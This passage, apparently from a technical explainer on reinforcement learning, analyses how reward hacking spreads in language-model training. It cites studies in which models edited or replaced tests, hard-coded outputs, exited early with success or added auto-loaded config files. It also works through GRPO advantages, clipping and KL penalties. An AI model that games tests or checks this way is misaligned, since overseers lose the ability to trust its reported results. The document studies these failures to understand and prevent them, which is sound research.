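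Other parts of the training setup also made a large difference. Deng and colleagues found that reordering the same problems could delay the takeover by 96.6% on average. Starting with the easy problems tended to make it happen earlier, possibly because this left the hard ones for late in training, when few honest solutions competed with the hacks. Sampling more rollouts per problem could also speed it up, since a larger group is more likely to include a rare hack. But increasing rollouts per problem from 16 to 64 also quadrupled the total per step, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of group size.

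A single starting rate can also include several kinds of violation. In another version of their experiment, Deng and colleagues showed the model a few example tests and rewarded any solution that passed them. Many early responses passed with a wrong algorithm. Fewer hard-coded the expected outputs, yet hard-coding eventually dominated. It passes the examples more reliably than a wrong algorithm, which passes only by chance.

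Wu and Tang (2026), in *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*, found that frequent violations faded early in training and then returned. They gave Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct write access to the tests for LeetCode problems, without suggesting that they use it. From the first step, many rollouts rewrote the tests. Most of these attempts failed because the model's own code couldn't pass the new tests, so tampering earned little reward for about the first ten steps, and the models turned to honest attempts. After about step 25, the models began tampering again, this time replacing the checks with print statements, which could not fail. By the end, Phi-4-mini-instruct hacked 99.9% of the test problems and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct 78.9%. The pattern appeared with all five random seeds for both models.

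The covariance law explains the early decline in violations. If the coding agent's edits to test.py passed only 10% of the time, compared with 20% for its compliant attempts, training would reduce tampering no matter how common it was. The rate of *successful* violations, v · s_V, is therefore the quantity to measure before training. A hack that appears in 10% of rollouts and works 1% of the time produces as many rewarded rollouts as one that appears in 0.1% and always works.

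EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* trained Qwen3 models of 8 and 14 billion parameters on about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of exploit. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. The difference from the smaller Qwen3-4B is probably due in part to the tasks. Defining run_tests() works on every LeetCode problem, so each success reinforces the same exploit. With 26 kinds of exploit, one that works on a problem may not work on the next, and each has its own, lower starting rate.

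### Raising the rate with synthetic documents

Researchers who want to study a hack that a model almost never attempts can raise the hack's starting rate. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic did this with Claude models in the company's coding environments. They either described the hacks in the prompt or trained the model beforehand on synthetic documents about them. They mainly wanted to find out how else learning to hack changes a model.

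*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with open-weight models. The researchers generated about 70,000 documents, such as fake news articles and blog posts, that described three ways to fool the tests: returning an object that counts as equal to anything, exiting early with a success status, and adding a configuration file that the testing tool loads automatically.

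The documents mostly taught the models that the hacks exist. Asked general questions about reward hacking, the trained models mentioned these specific hacks 25% to 30% of the time, compared with 0% to 7% for the original models. On programming tasks with no hint in the prompt, the trained models used the hacks very rarely, and the original models never did. During reinforcement learning, two Olmo models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, learned to hack in both of their runs, while two GPT-OSS models, with 20 and 120 billion, did not in either. Hacking can therefore take over from a low but nonzero starting rate, but it does not always do so.

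The GPT-OSS result doesn't reflect a general resistance to hacking. EleutherAI fine-tuned models on 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on 13 others without asking them to hack. GPT-OSS 20B exploited about 25% of the new cases, compared with less than 5% for Qwen3 32B. The GPT-OSS models also learned to hack in Golechha and colleagues' experiment once the prompt described the hacks, even though the prompt also asked them not to use those hacks.

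### What a prohibition in the training prompt does

An instruction such as "do not edit test.py" changes which rollouts the policy produces but not the reward each one receives. Such an instruction therefore works mainly by lowering the starting rate of violation, and how well it holds up during training depends on whether attempts that obey it can succeed.

Suppose the coding agent tampers in 10% of rollouts without the instruction and 1% with it. If its compliant attempts start at a 20% success rate on every prompt, as in the running example, the instruction reduces the final violation rate from 35.7% to 4.8%. On prompts with no honest solution, tampering takes over either way, and the instruction only delays it.

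| Starting violation rate | Final rate if compliant success starts at 20% | Time to reach 50% if no honest solution exists |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35.7% | 2.2 |
| 1% | 4.8% | 4.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 6.9 |
| 0.01% | 0.05% | 9.2 |

Each tenfold reduction in the starting rate adds the same delay, about 2.3 units of time. This delay is the only protection on such prompts, though a strong enough prohibition might outlast the training run or keep violations out of the sampled rollouts altogether.

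Golechha and colleagues tested prohibitions under conditions close to those in the last column. They removed the programming problems that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve in a single try, which left few that a small model was likely to solve honestly. The prompt described the three hacks and asked the model not to use them. All four models still learned to hack under most of the KL penalties tested. The researchers then trained Olmo 7B with six versions of the prompt, ranging from a request to hack to an instruction not to. It learned to hack with every version, fastest with those that encouraged hacking and more slowly with the rest, as the arithmetic predicts when honest success is rare.

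Khalifa and colleagues tried two bans in the Countdown-Code prompt, which look more successful at first. Both kept hacking below 20% and worked faster than penalties in the reward. The stricter ban included a warning that any attempt to bypass the checks would invalidate the solution, although the reward didn't enforce this.

But genuine solutions disappeared under the stricter ban, and the milder one left about half as many as clean fine-tuning did. The covariance law doesn't explain this loss, since honest solutions still earned reward. The low hacking rate is also hard to reconcile with the loss, because once honest success is zero, any hack among the rollouts has the largest possible advantage and should spread quickly. Either the ban kept hacks out of nearly all rollouts or training had broken down in some more general way. In both cases, the low rate is weak evidence about whether the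 ban would hold in a model that was learning normally.

A prohibition can even raise the starting rate if it draws attention to the forbidden behaviour. Prime Intellect secretly rewarded the word "silver" while a system prompt told the model not to write about metals or metallic colours. With Llama 1B, use of the word began rising sharply at step 41, compared with step 64 without that instruction. With Llama 3B, the rise began at step 53 instead of 66. The company suggests that mentioning metals makes related words more likely and that small models handle negation less reliably. These are tiny models and apparently single runs, so the result may not carry over to larger ones. Still, it is a reason to measure the violation rate with and without a prohibition before relying on one.

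Developers can also try to discourage hacking by training a model to follow certain rules or hold certain values before reinforcement learning. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) tested this kind of character training on gpt-oss-20b and found that it did not prevent reward hacking after training in exploitable coding environments. Character training has a similar limitation to a prompt, because a successful hack still earns the same reward.

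### Observed results against the simple prediction

In the running example, the filter baseline predicts that the coding agent's violation rate rises from 1% to only 4.8%. Several experiments ended with rates far above what the baseline predicts for them. In one of them, Qwen3-4B solved about 20% of its LeetCode training problems honestly before training, much like the coding agent, and hacked in 0.09% of responses. If every problem had been equally hard, the baseline predicts that hacking would have levelled off at about 0.45%. After training, the model hacked in 79% of responses on the test problems.

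For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in Countdown-Code, a rise from 1.2% to 85% would require honest attempts to succeed only about once in 470 tries at the start. This seems very unlikely, since the model had just been trained on about 15,400 correct solutions.

Part of the discrepancy comes from treating all problems as equally hard. Suppose the coding agent averages 20% because it always solves a fifth of the prompts honestly and never solves the other four fifths honestly. It still tampers in 1% of rollouts on both kinds. On the prompts it can solve, tampering brings no advantage, so it stays at 1%. On the others, only tampering earns a reward, so it approaches 100%. The overall violation rate ends at about 80%, even though the same starting averages gave 4.8% before. Real problem sets lie between these extremes, so a high final rate doesn't by itself refute the filter baseline.

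Differences in difficulty probably don't fully explain the Countdown-Code result, however. After clean fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up solving about 78% of problems honestly. If hacks had spread only to the remaining problems, they would have reached roughly 22%, not 85%. The 22% estimate could be somewhat low, because hacks might also replace honest solutions on problems that the model initially solved very rarely.

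The decline in honest solutions is stronger evidence. Under the filter baseline, every rewarded response becomes more probable or stays as it was, so the rate of honest solutions can't fall on any prompt. Yet Khalifa and colleagues saw that rate fall in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B as hacking increased. Wu and Tang's results also support this. When they removed write access after training, Phi-4-mini-instruct solved only 1.2% of LeetCode problems, compared with 12.0% for a version whose training had penalised signs of shortcut-taking in the model's internal activity. The filter baseline can explain why hacks become common on problems a model cannot solve, but not why the model produces fewer honest solutions when they earn the same reward.

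## Group-relative advantages and the rare violating success

The covariance law compares each rollout's reward with the true pass rate on its prompt. In practice, training must estimate that rate from a few rollouts, and GRPO then rescales each rollout's difference from the estimate. The rescaling gives a success much more weight when it is the only one in its group. On a problem the agent can't solve honestly, the only success is likely to be a violation, and it gets this extra weight.

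### GRPO step by step

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO as a simpler form of proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older method that trains a second network, the value model, to predict the reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. One round works as follows:

1. The current policy generates G rollouts for a prompt, usually 8 or 16, and the grader scores each one.
2. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward, μ, from the reward r_i of each rollout.
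3. It divides the result by σ, the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This gives the advantage, A_i = (r_i − μ)/σ.
4. It assigns A_i to every token in rollout i.
5. It changes the weights so that tokens with a positive advantage become more probable and tokens with a negative advantage less probable. *Clipping* ends the push on a token once its probability has moved by a set fraction, often 20%, from its value in step 1.

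When rewards are 0 or 1 and k of the G rollouts succeed, σ equals √(k(G − k))/G, and the advantages become

success: √((G − k)/k)

failure: −√(k/(G − k))

Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, gives the same weights in terms of the pass rate. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, stress that the content of a rollout plays no part in them. Only the number of successes in the group matters. For a group of 16, the advantages are:

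| Successes out of 16 | Each success | Each failure | Each success, without dividing by σ | Each failure, without dividing by σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 | +0.94 | −0.06 |
| 3 | +2.08 | −0.48 | +0.81 | −0.19 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 | +0.06 | −0.94 |
| 16 | 0 | none | 0 | none |

### Where a violation gains most

Suppose the coding agent faces a bug it can't fix, and one of its 16 rollouts edits test.py. Only that rollout passes. It receives an advantage of +3.87, and each of the 15 compliant failures receives −0.26. If seven of the compliant rollouts had also passed, the rollout that edited test.py would have received +1. With 14 compliant passes it would have received +0.26, and with 15 it would have received 0.

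The number of compliant rollouts that pass depends partly on chance, so the next table averages over the possible groups. Each group is assumed to have one rollout that violates the rule and passes, and 15 that comply.

| Success rate of compliant rollouts | Average advantage of the violation | Without dividing by σ |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.87 | 0.94 |
| 20% | 1.88 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 0.97 | 0.47 |
| 95% | 0.16 | 0.05 |

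The advantages in a group sum to zero, so the compliant rollouts together lose whatever the violation gains. When compliant rollouts succeed reliably, there is therefore almost no pressure to violate. Chen and colleagues trained a model on mathematics for 20 epochs, and the problems it solved in at least seven of eight attempts grew from 16.0% to 64.3% of the total weight. By the end of a run like that, a rule that conflicts with success would come under little pressure on most prompts, and the remaining pressure would come from the problems the model still couldn't solve.

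The same arithmetic can protect a rule that helps agents succeed. If agents that skip the error log usually fail, then a lone violating failure among 15 compliant successes gets an advantage of −3.87, and training suppresses it as strongly as it would promote a lone violating success among 15 failures.

The figure of 3.87 exaggerates how fast the policy changes on hard problems. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* proves that a group's whole update equals σ times the difference between the average gradient of its successes and that of its failures. For a group of 16, σ is 0.24 with one success and 0.50 with eight. If the difference in average gradients is the same size, a group with one success therefore produces about half as large an update as an evenly split group, but the average gradient of its successes comes entirely from that one rollout.

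Dividing by σ also doesn't favour a violating success over a compliant one on the same prompt, because a lone compliant success also gets +3.87. For an idealised table policy, the division changes how fast training proceeds on a prompt but not the final ratio of violating to compliant successes, so the filter baseline still holds there. But it does change the balance between prompts, making more of a run's limited steps count on those where success is rare. On Big-Math, a set of 215,608 mathematics problems with measured solve rates, the same paper estimates that dividing by σ raises the share of gradient weight on very easy and very hard prompts from 13.9% to 24.7%. If violations are the main way to succeed on the very hard prompts, the extra weight there goes to violations.

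### Changing the formula

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, call this reweighting a difficulty bias and remove it. Their version, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), skips the division by σ, which gives the right-hand columns of the tables above. A lone success then gets an advantage of 0.94, which is 1.9 times the 0.5 for a success in an evenly split group. Under GRPO, the ratio is 3.9. The lone violation still gets the largest advantage, but by a smaller margin.

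Dr. GRPO also drops the original GRPO's division of each rollout's contribution by its length. That division gives each token in a successful 500-token rollout ten times the weight of a token in a successful 5,000-token one. Liu and colleagues were concerned with mathematics, where this favours short correct answers and penalises long wrong ones less per token. It could also matter for constraints, because rewriting a test usually takes fewer tokens than repairing a program. Tampering would then grow faster than an honest repair that earned the same reward, which cannot happen under the filter baseline. *DAPO* avoids this by dividing by the total number of tokens in the group, so every token in the group has the same weight.

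Removing these divisions does not seem to reduce accuracy much. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a model with one billion parameters did 0.3 and 1.8 percentage points better with Dr. GRPO in two runs, about what one would expect from chance. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with both methods, and the average scores on eight mathematics benchmarks were 34.23% and 34.24%. Neither experiment measured rule-breaking, so a benefit for compliance is so far only predicted from the arithmetic.

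DAPO keeps the division by σ but discards every group in which all rollouts pass or all fail, then samples more prompts until the batch is full. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that this discards most of the hardest and easiest prompts and narrows training to the middle. It could also weaken constraints. When a problem has no honest solution, a group without a violation fails completely and is discarded, so DAPO trains only on the groups that contain one. With the coding agent's violation rate of 1%, violations would make up 6.7% of the rollouts in those groups.

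In the uneven problem set from earlier, the agent always solves a fifth of the problems honestly and never solves the rest honestly. In an ordinary batch of 512 groups, about 61 would produce an update, all because of a violation. DAPO would keep sampling until it had 512 such groups. This case is extreme. If the agent solved 20% of its attempts on every prompt, 97.6% of groups would contain both passes and failures anyway, and DAPO's filter would hardly matter.

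Some methods deliberately increase the weight of rare successes. *Learning from Hard Prompts* modifies DAPO to increase the advantage of correct responses on hard prompts, so that the model learns more from problems it seldom solves. Responses that violate a constraint but are still graded correct would get the same increase.

Wang and colleagues take the opposite approach because they worry about lucky guesses. On a multiple-choice question with four options, guessing would produce an average of four correct answers in a group of 16. A group with only one correct answer has done worse than chance, yet GRPO gives that answer an advantage of +3.87. Their alternative, SignBalance, gives every success the same fixed advantage and scales the penalties for failures so that the group's advantages still sum to zero. It matched GRPO on mathematics with open-ended answers and did better on questions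 with few possible answers and on search tasks.

For the coding agent, SignBalance would remove the extra weight on a lone violation, but also some of the protection that comes from reliable honest success. A violating success would get the full fixed advantage even with 14 compliant successes beside it, as long as one rollout in the group failed. Under GRPO, its advantage in that group would be only 0.26.

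### The same credit for every step

Every action in a rollout shares one advantage. Wang and colleagues note that a search agent that takes several unnecessary steps to reach the right answer therefore gets the same credit as one that searches directly.

Suppose that all 16 of the coding agent's rollouts read solution.py. Four of them also open test.py, and one of those four edits it and passes. The other 15 rollouts fail. Adding up the advantages of the rollouts that contain each step shows roughly how training treats it:

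| Step | Rollouts that contain it | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Reading solution.py | 16 | 0 |
| Opening test.py | 4 | +3.10 |
| Editing test.py | 1 | +3.87 |
| Submitting with test.py unchanged | 15 | −3.87 |

The updates to steps that appear in every rollout cancel out, though only approximately in a language model, because the same action follows different text in each rollout. Opening test.py is harmless and often useful, but it gets almost as much reinforcement as the edit because it happened to come before the edit. Training also discourages submitting the work with the tests unchanged, which is what the user asked for. Over many groups, the updates to harmless steps that are equally common in successes and failures should still average out, leaving the edit as the step most consistently associated with success.

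More precise credit assignment would probably make the problem worse. PPO's value model estimates the chance of success at each point in the rollout. For the coding agent, it might predict 20% before the edit and nearly 100% after it. The edit would then get a large advantage, while later steps would get one close to zero because the value model already predicted success. Training would stop reinforcing some of the harmless steps but would reinforce the violation just as much. A value model can also produce an update when all 16 rollouts pass or all 16 fail, if its prediction was wrong. Liu and colleagues explain that most developers avoid value models because training a second network takes a lot of compute.

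A more precise training signal helps compliance only when part of it depends on whether the model followed the rule, as with the penalty Li and Shi attach to the offending action.

### Errors on hard prompts and the growth of success

A group of 16 gives a poor estimate of a very low pass rate. In *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove that in groups with both successes and failures, correct answers to hard prompts get too small an advantage on average, and wrong answers to easy prompts get too small a penalty. When the true pass rate is below 1 in G, where G is the group size, every advantage in such a group is too low. The bias is limited to the groups that produce updates, since the error averages to zero when groups with identical rewards are included.

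On a problem with no honest solution, the coding agent passes 1% of the time, always by tampering. A success would have an advantage of 0.99 measured against the true pass rate, but at most 0.94 in a group of 16, because the success itself raises the group's average. After dividing by the standard deviation, the advantage would be 9.95 using the true pass rate, but is at most 3.87 in the group. A small group therefore limits how strongly GRPO can reinforce a rare violation.

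Yang and colleagues see the low weight as a fault because it slows learning on hard problems, so they give those problems more weight. This improved accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks. The correction would also weaken the accidental limit on rare violations, because it uses only rewards, which don't reflect whether a constraint was violated.

Mroueh studies what repeated rounds of GRPO converge to, assuming a KL penalty, no clipping and a policy that can take any form. In each round, the best policy multiplies the reference policy's probability of every success by one factor and of every failure by a smaller one. He proves that the pass rate settles above the reference policy's, which he calls success amplification. His result covers only the pass rate, not how the successes came about. For the coding agent, a penalty coefficient of β = 1 would raise the pass rate from 20.8% to about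 70%. Because every success is scaled by the same factor, tampering would remain 4.8% of all successes, so the violation rate would rise from 1% to 3.4%. With the far smaller coefficients that are usually used (0.001 for Wang and colleagues), the pass rate approaches 100% and the violation rate approaches 4.8%, as under the filter baseline.

### What clipping limits

With the usual clip of 0.2, a token with a positive advantage that starts at a probability of 0.01 can rise to about 0.012 in one round. For a token that starts at 0.85, the limit is 1.02, which is higher than any probability can be, so clipping never stops it from rising.

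If the agent's decision to edit test.py depended on a single token with a probability of 1%, it would take at least 22 rounds at this pace to reach 50%. An upper clip of 0.28 would allow a rise to 1.28% in the first round and cut the minimum to 16 rounds. The limit applies to each token separately, so the probability of an action that depends on several tokens can grow faster. An action that requires two tokens with a probability of 10% each also starts at 1%, but it reaches 1.44% if both tokens rise to 12%.

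Clipping slows a rare violation, but 22 rounds is a small part of a run of 1,000. Wang and colleagues point out that clipping restricts the change in probability, not the advantage. At the first gradient step of a round, the probabilities haven't changed yet, so the full advantage of 3.87 applies, and a large step can overshoot the limit before clipping takes effect.

Developers have reasons to loosen the upper limit. DAPO sets separate upper and lower clipping limits. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* quotes the explanation that the usual upper limit restricts how much unlikely tokens can gain probability and makes the model's responses too similar. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) supports this with three runs of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Removing the upper limit improved the model's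 chance of solving a problem at least once in 32 attempts, while average accuracy stayed about the same. The change helps unlikely responses in general, including honest solutions to hard problems and possibly violations.

### Habits that changed under random rewards

The argument so far has been that the reward puts no pressure on a habit unless the habit is associated with success. Random rewards are a severe test of this, because they have no association with anything the model does. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used them to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO. The model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Its habit of writing Python-style code, which it could not run, also grew, from about 65% of solutions to more than 90%. Llama3 and OLMo2 models often gained nothing from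 random rewards.

Shao and colleagues attribute the change to clipping. Random rewards push each token up and down equally often. For a token with a probability of 0.85, clipping never limits the upward pushes, but it stops the downward ones at 0.68. Common habits would therefore become more common even though the reward didn't favour them. The slides for *Spurious Rewards* (2025), which use the 0.85 example, report little or no average improvement without clipping. If this explanation is right, clipping should slightly strengthen compliance in an agent that complies 99% of the time, and slightly strengthen violation in one that usually violates.

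Later experiments cast doubt on this explanation. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the training with the same model and found that clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. They calculated that the ordinary part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the part due to clipping. Accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Without clipping, a model from the Llama family also improved from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, although that run broke down around step 150. In the paper's account, stronger models benefit because most of their responses are already correct, so random rewards do less damage.

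Another possibility is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had seen the test problems before, as *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), the model could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a newer benchmark that the model couldn't have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open, partly because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

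Mao and colleagues found a result that none of the three explanations fully covers. They took two versions of OLMo-2 7B, one from the end of its main training and one from slightly later, after further training on more carefully chosen data. In 16 pairs of runs, both versions learned from the same stored rollouts with the same random rewards. With rollouts from the earlier version, accuracy rose by an average of 0.6 percentage points in the earlier version and 4.5 in the later one. With rollouts from the later version, the gains were 2.9 and 13.7 points. Memorisation is an unlikely cause because the test problems were synthetic. Both versions also saw the same number of rewarded wrong answers, so something in their weights must have made them respond differently.

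The runs also varied widely. The later version started at 13.5% and reached 80.0% in its best run, though the average gain for that set of rollouts was only 4.5 points. Random rewards still produce large updates because the average size of the advantage in a group of 16 is 0.97, close to what an evenly split group gives with real rewards. These updates have no consistent direction, but they may not cancel out in any single run, and through shared weights they can change the model's habits substantially.

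None of these experiments measured compliance with a rule, but they show that a habit can change substantially without earning more reward. This makes any single training run harder to interpret. If the coding agent's violation rate rose from 1% to 5%, tampering might have earned more reward, or the training procedure might have raised the rate by itself. Shao and colleagues recommend training with spurious rewards as a control. Repeating such a control several times would show how far the violation rate moves when violations have no advantage.

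## The KL penalty and what it holds in place

If training can shift a habit without rewarding it, a developer may want the objective to resist drift. The usual tool is the KL penalty, but its mathematical guarantee covers only the mix of compliant and violating rollouts among those with equal reward. The overall violation rate can therefore still move away from its starting value, even when the reference policy follows the rule in most rollouts.

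### The best policy under a penalty

For a single prompt, the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · Σ π(y) · ln(π(y) / π_ref(y))

where π_ref is the reference policy and both sums run over all possible responses. Because r(y) equals β · ln e^(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β · Σ π(y) · ln(π(y) / (π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β)))

The products π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) don't sum to one, but dividing each by their total, Z, gives a probability distribution π*. The objective then becomes

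J(π) = β · ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The divergence in the second is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π*. The best policy is therefore

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives this proof for whole sequences of an agent's actions. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior, the factor e^(r(y)/β) is the evidence, and the best policy is the posterior. A large β makes the evidence weak, so the policy barely moves. As β approaches zero, the evidence becomes conclusive, and the posterior becomes the reference policy conditioned on success. The coding agent's final violation rate is then the probability that a rollout from the original agent tampered with the tests, given that it passed,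 which is 0.01/0.208, or 4.8%.

Removing the penalty is different from making it very small. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that when β is exactly zero, the objective doesn't include the reference model, so all policies that always succeed are tied. Even a tiny positive β breaks the tie in favour of the policy that keeps the reference model's relative probabilities among successful responses.

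### What stays fixed and what moves

Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another gives

π*(y) / π*(y′) = (π_ref(y) / π_ref(y′)) · e^((r(y) − r(y′))/β)

If the two rewards are equal, the last factor is 1 and the odds between the responses stay as they were in the reference policy. This is the filter baseline again, and Li and colleagues state that it holds at the optimum for every positive β. For the coding agent, the optimum looks like this (a *nat* is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural):

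| β | Pass rate | Violation rate | Violations among successes | Divergence from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 20.8% | 1.0% | 4.8% | 0 |
| 1 | 41.7% | 2.0% | 4.8% | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 66.0% | 3.2% | 4.8% | 0.47 |
| 0.2 | 97.5% | 4.7% | 4.8% | 1.42 |
| Approaching 0 | 100% | 4.8% | 4.8% | 1.57 |

The penalty preserves the share of violations among successes, while the overall violation rate rises in step with the pass rate. A developer can keep tampering rare by raising β, but this lowers the pass rate in the same proportion. The violation rate of 2.0% at β = 1 is lower than the 3.4% calculated earlier from Mroueh's analysis because GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation. For rewards of 0 and 1, the standard deviation is at most 0.5, so the division at least doubles the gap between success and failure and makes the same β at most half as strong.

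As before, the violation rate's limit depends on how often compliant rollouts pass. If only 1% of them passed, the violation rate would approach 50% as β fell. On a prompt with no compliant solution, setting β to 0.5 would keep the tampering rate down to 6.9%, but it would also keep the pass rate on the table's ordinary prompts down to 66%.

The guarantee applies to each prompt separately. Li and colleagues show that the share of violations among all successes can change even when the share on every prompt stays fixed. In the uneven problem set from earlier, where only a fifth of the prompts have honest solutions, tampering rises from 4.8% of all successes to about 80%, because each prompt where only tampering works now contributes as many successes as any other. A developer looking only at the pooled figure might conclude that the penalty had failed, even though it had kept the share on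 each prompt fixed, as the formula predicts.

Korbak and colleagues' reading also suggests that a stronger guarantee would need a target distribution that gives violations zero probability. They describe one for a chatbot that must never curse, in which every text with a curse has probability zero and all other texts keep their relative probabilities. The same kind of target for the coding agent would exclude edits to test.py, but defining it requires checking for those edits, so the reward would then include the constraint.

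### What a departure costs

Suppose the reference policy shows a behaviour 1% of the time and the trained policy shows it every time, with the relative probabilities of the responses that show it unchanged. The KL divergence is then ln(1/0.01), or about 4.6 nats. At β = 0.001, the penalty is 0.0046, less than half of one percent of the reward for a single success. If the behaviour is a cheat that always succeeds, then on a prompt with no honest solution the same change raises the expected reward from 0.01 to 1.

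Three ways for the coding agent to pass every time show how little the penalty separates them at β = 0.001:

| Policy | Divergence (nats) | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Same mix of successes as the reference policy | 1.57 | 0.9984 |
| Only compliant successes | 1.62 | 0.9984 |
| Only violating successes | 4.61 | 0.9954 |

The first policy is the best of the three, but its lead over the one that always tampers is only 0.003.

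The penalty is much better at keeping out behaviour that is extremely rare in the reference policy than behaviour that is only uncommon. When an act is the only way to succeed, it becomes common at the optimum if its reference probability is well above e^(−1/β), and stays rare if it is well below. At β = 0.1 the threshold is about 1 in 22,000, so a hack with a reference probability of one in a million would reach only 2.2%, while one that started at 1% would reach 99.6%. At β = 0.001 the threshold is about 1 in 10^434, so the penalty excludes almost nothing.

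In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics with a small language model as the judge. Without a KL penalty, the accuracy of the 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. With the penalty, it rose to 55.5%. Models fooled the judge with excessive brackets and new HTML tags, which the penalty discourages because an ordinary model would seldom write them. When a program checked the answers instead, the penalty made little difference to the larger model and reduced a smaller one's accuracy from 52.1% to 44.2%. The protection may not carry over to coding agents, for which editing a test file is more ordinary than writing stray brackets. It mostly failed in Golechha and colleagues' coding experiments.

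### Why a small penalty responds slowly

The optimum describes where training would end if it ran long enough. Under multiplicative updates, one can also calculate how fast the penalty works. Let D be the amount by which the log-odds between two equally rewarded responses have moved from their value in the reference policy. Then

dD/dt = −β · D

At β = 0.001, D takes 693 units of time to halve, while the reward takes only about six units to raise the coding agent's honest success rate from 20% to 99%. If something else, such as updates from other prompts, disturbs the mix of successes, the penalty will have barely begun to restore it by the time the agent has learned the task.

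A steady disturbance also shifts the point to which the policy returns. If shared weights push the log-odds of violation up by u per unit of time, D settles at u/β. With β = 0.001, a push of 0.0023 would eventually multiply the odds of violation by ten. The reward's push in favour of success over failure is 1, more than 400 times as strong. Raising β pulls a model back towards the reference mix, as Li and colleagues found with a small multiplication model, but few developers of reasoning models use a large β.

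### Penalties in published recipes

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's account of its reasoning models, uses a KL coefficient of 0.001. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the same value when training on school mathematics. *Through the Valley* (2025) and NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) use 0.0001, which reduces the penalty for raising a behaviour's probability from 1% to 100% to 0.00046. *DeepTool* (2026), which trains models to reason with tools, sets the coefficient to zero. According to Ackermann and colleagues, the teams behind GLM-4.5 and Olmo also dropped the penalty, while the Kimi team kept it for stability.

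Developers often keep the KL penalty to stabilize training rather than to keep the model close to the original. In small experiments with sparse rewards, *Target Policy Optimization* found that GRPO got worse during training without a KL penalty. But the penalty in those experiments measured distance from the policy that had just generated the rollouts. Thatкind of penalty stabilizes the next few updates but does nothing to preserve habits the model had before training.

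The formula in the code usually differs from the one in the derivation too. Programs estimate the divergence from the sampled tokens. The estimate in *DeepTool*, *Scaling Up RL* and *DeepSeek-R1* is

π_ref/π − ln(π_ref/π) − 1

Its average over samples from the current policy is the intended divergence. But when a program differentiates this expression directly, holding the samples fixed, the average gradient is that of the reverse quantity, KL(π_ref ‖ π). For a single choice among responses, the best policy then has the form

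π(y) = β · π_ref(y) / (λ − r(y))

where λ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Equally rewarded responses still keep their reference odds, so the filter baseline survives the substitution. The speed at which rewards raise the pass rate does change. At β = 1, the coding agent would end at a pass rate of 45.6% and a violation rate of 2.2%, instead of 41.7% and 2.0%.

The reward arrives at the end of a response, while the penalty applies to every token, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. The GRPO loss that *DeepTool* uses divides both terms by the number of tokens, so length alone doesn't change the balance between them. But a developer who monitors the average divergence per token will see little sign of a departure, because 4.6 nats spread over 5,000 tokens is only 0.0009 nats per token. If the agent always tampers, but only on one prompt in a hundred, the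 average over all prompts is a hundred times smaller.

Developers can stop training when the average KL divergence reaches a limit. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that explicit penalties often change little compared with this approach. But a limit on the average still allows the model to diverge greatly on prompts where tampering increases the reward, as long as it diverges very little elsewhere.

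### When the reference policy moves

Some recipes replace the reference policy during training. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with rule-based rewards, without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions. The run lasted 10,400 steps, and DeepSeek replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps, using 26 references in total.

According to NVIDIA's team, the KL penalty can come to dominate the objective as training continues, leaving little room for further learning. The team therefore replaced the reference policy and reset the optimiser's state when validation results worsened or stopped improving. After one such reset, coding performance recovered from a sharp decline.

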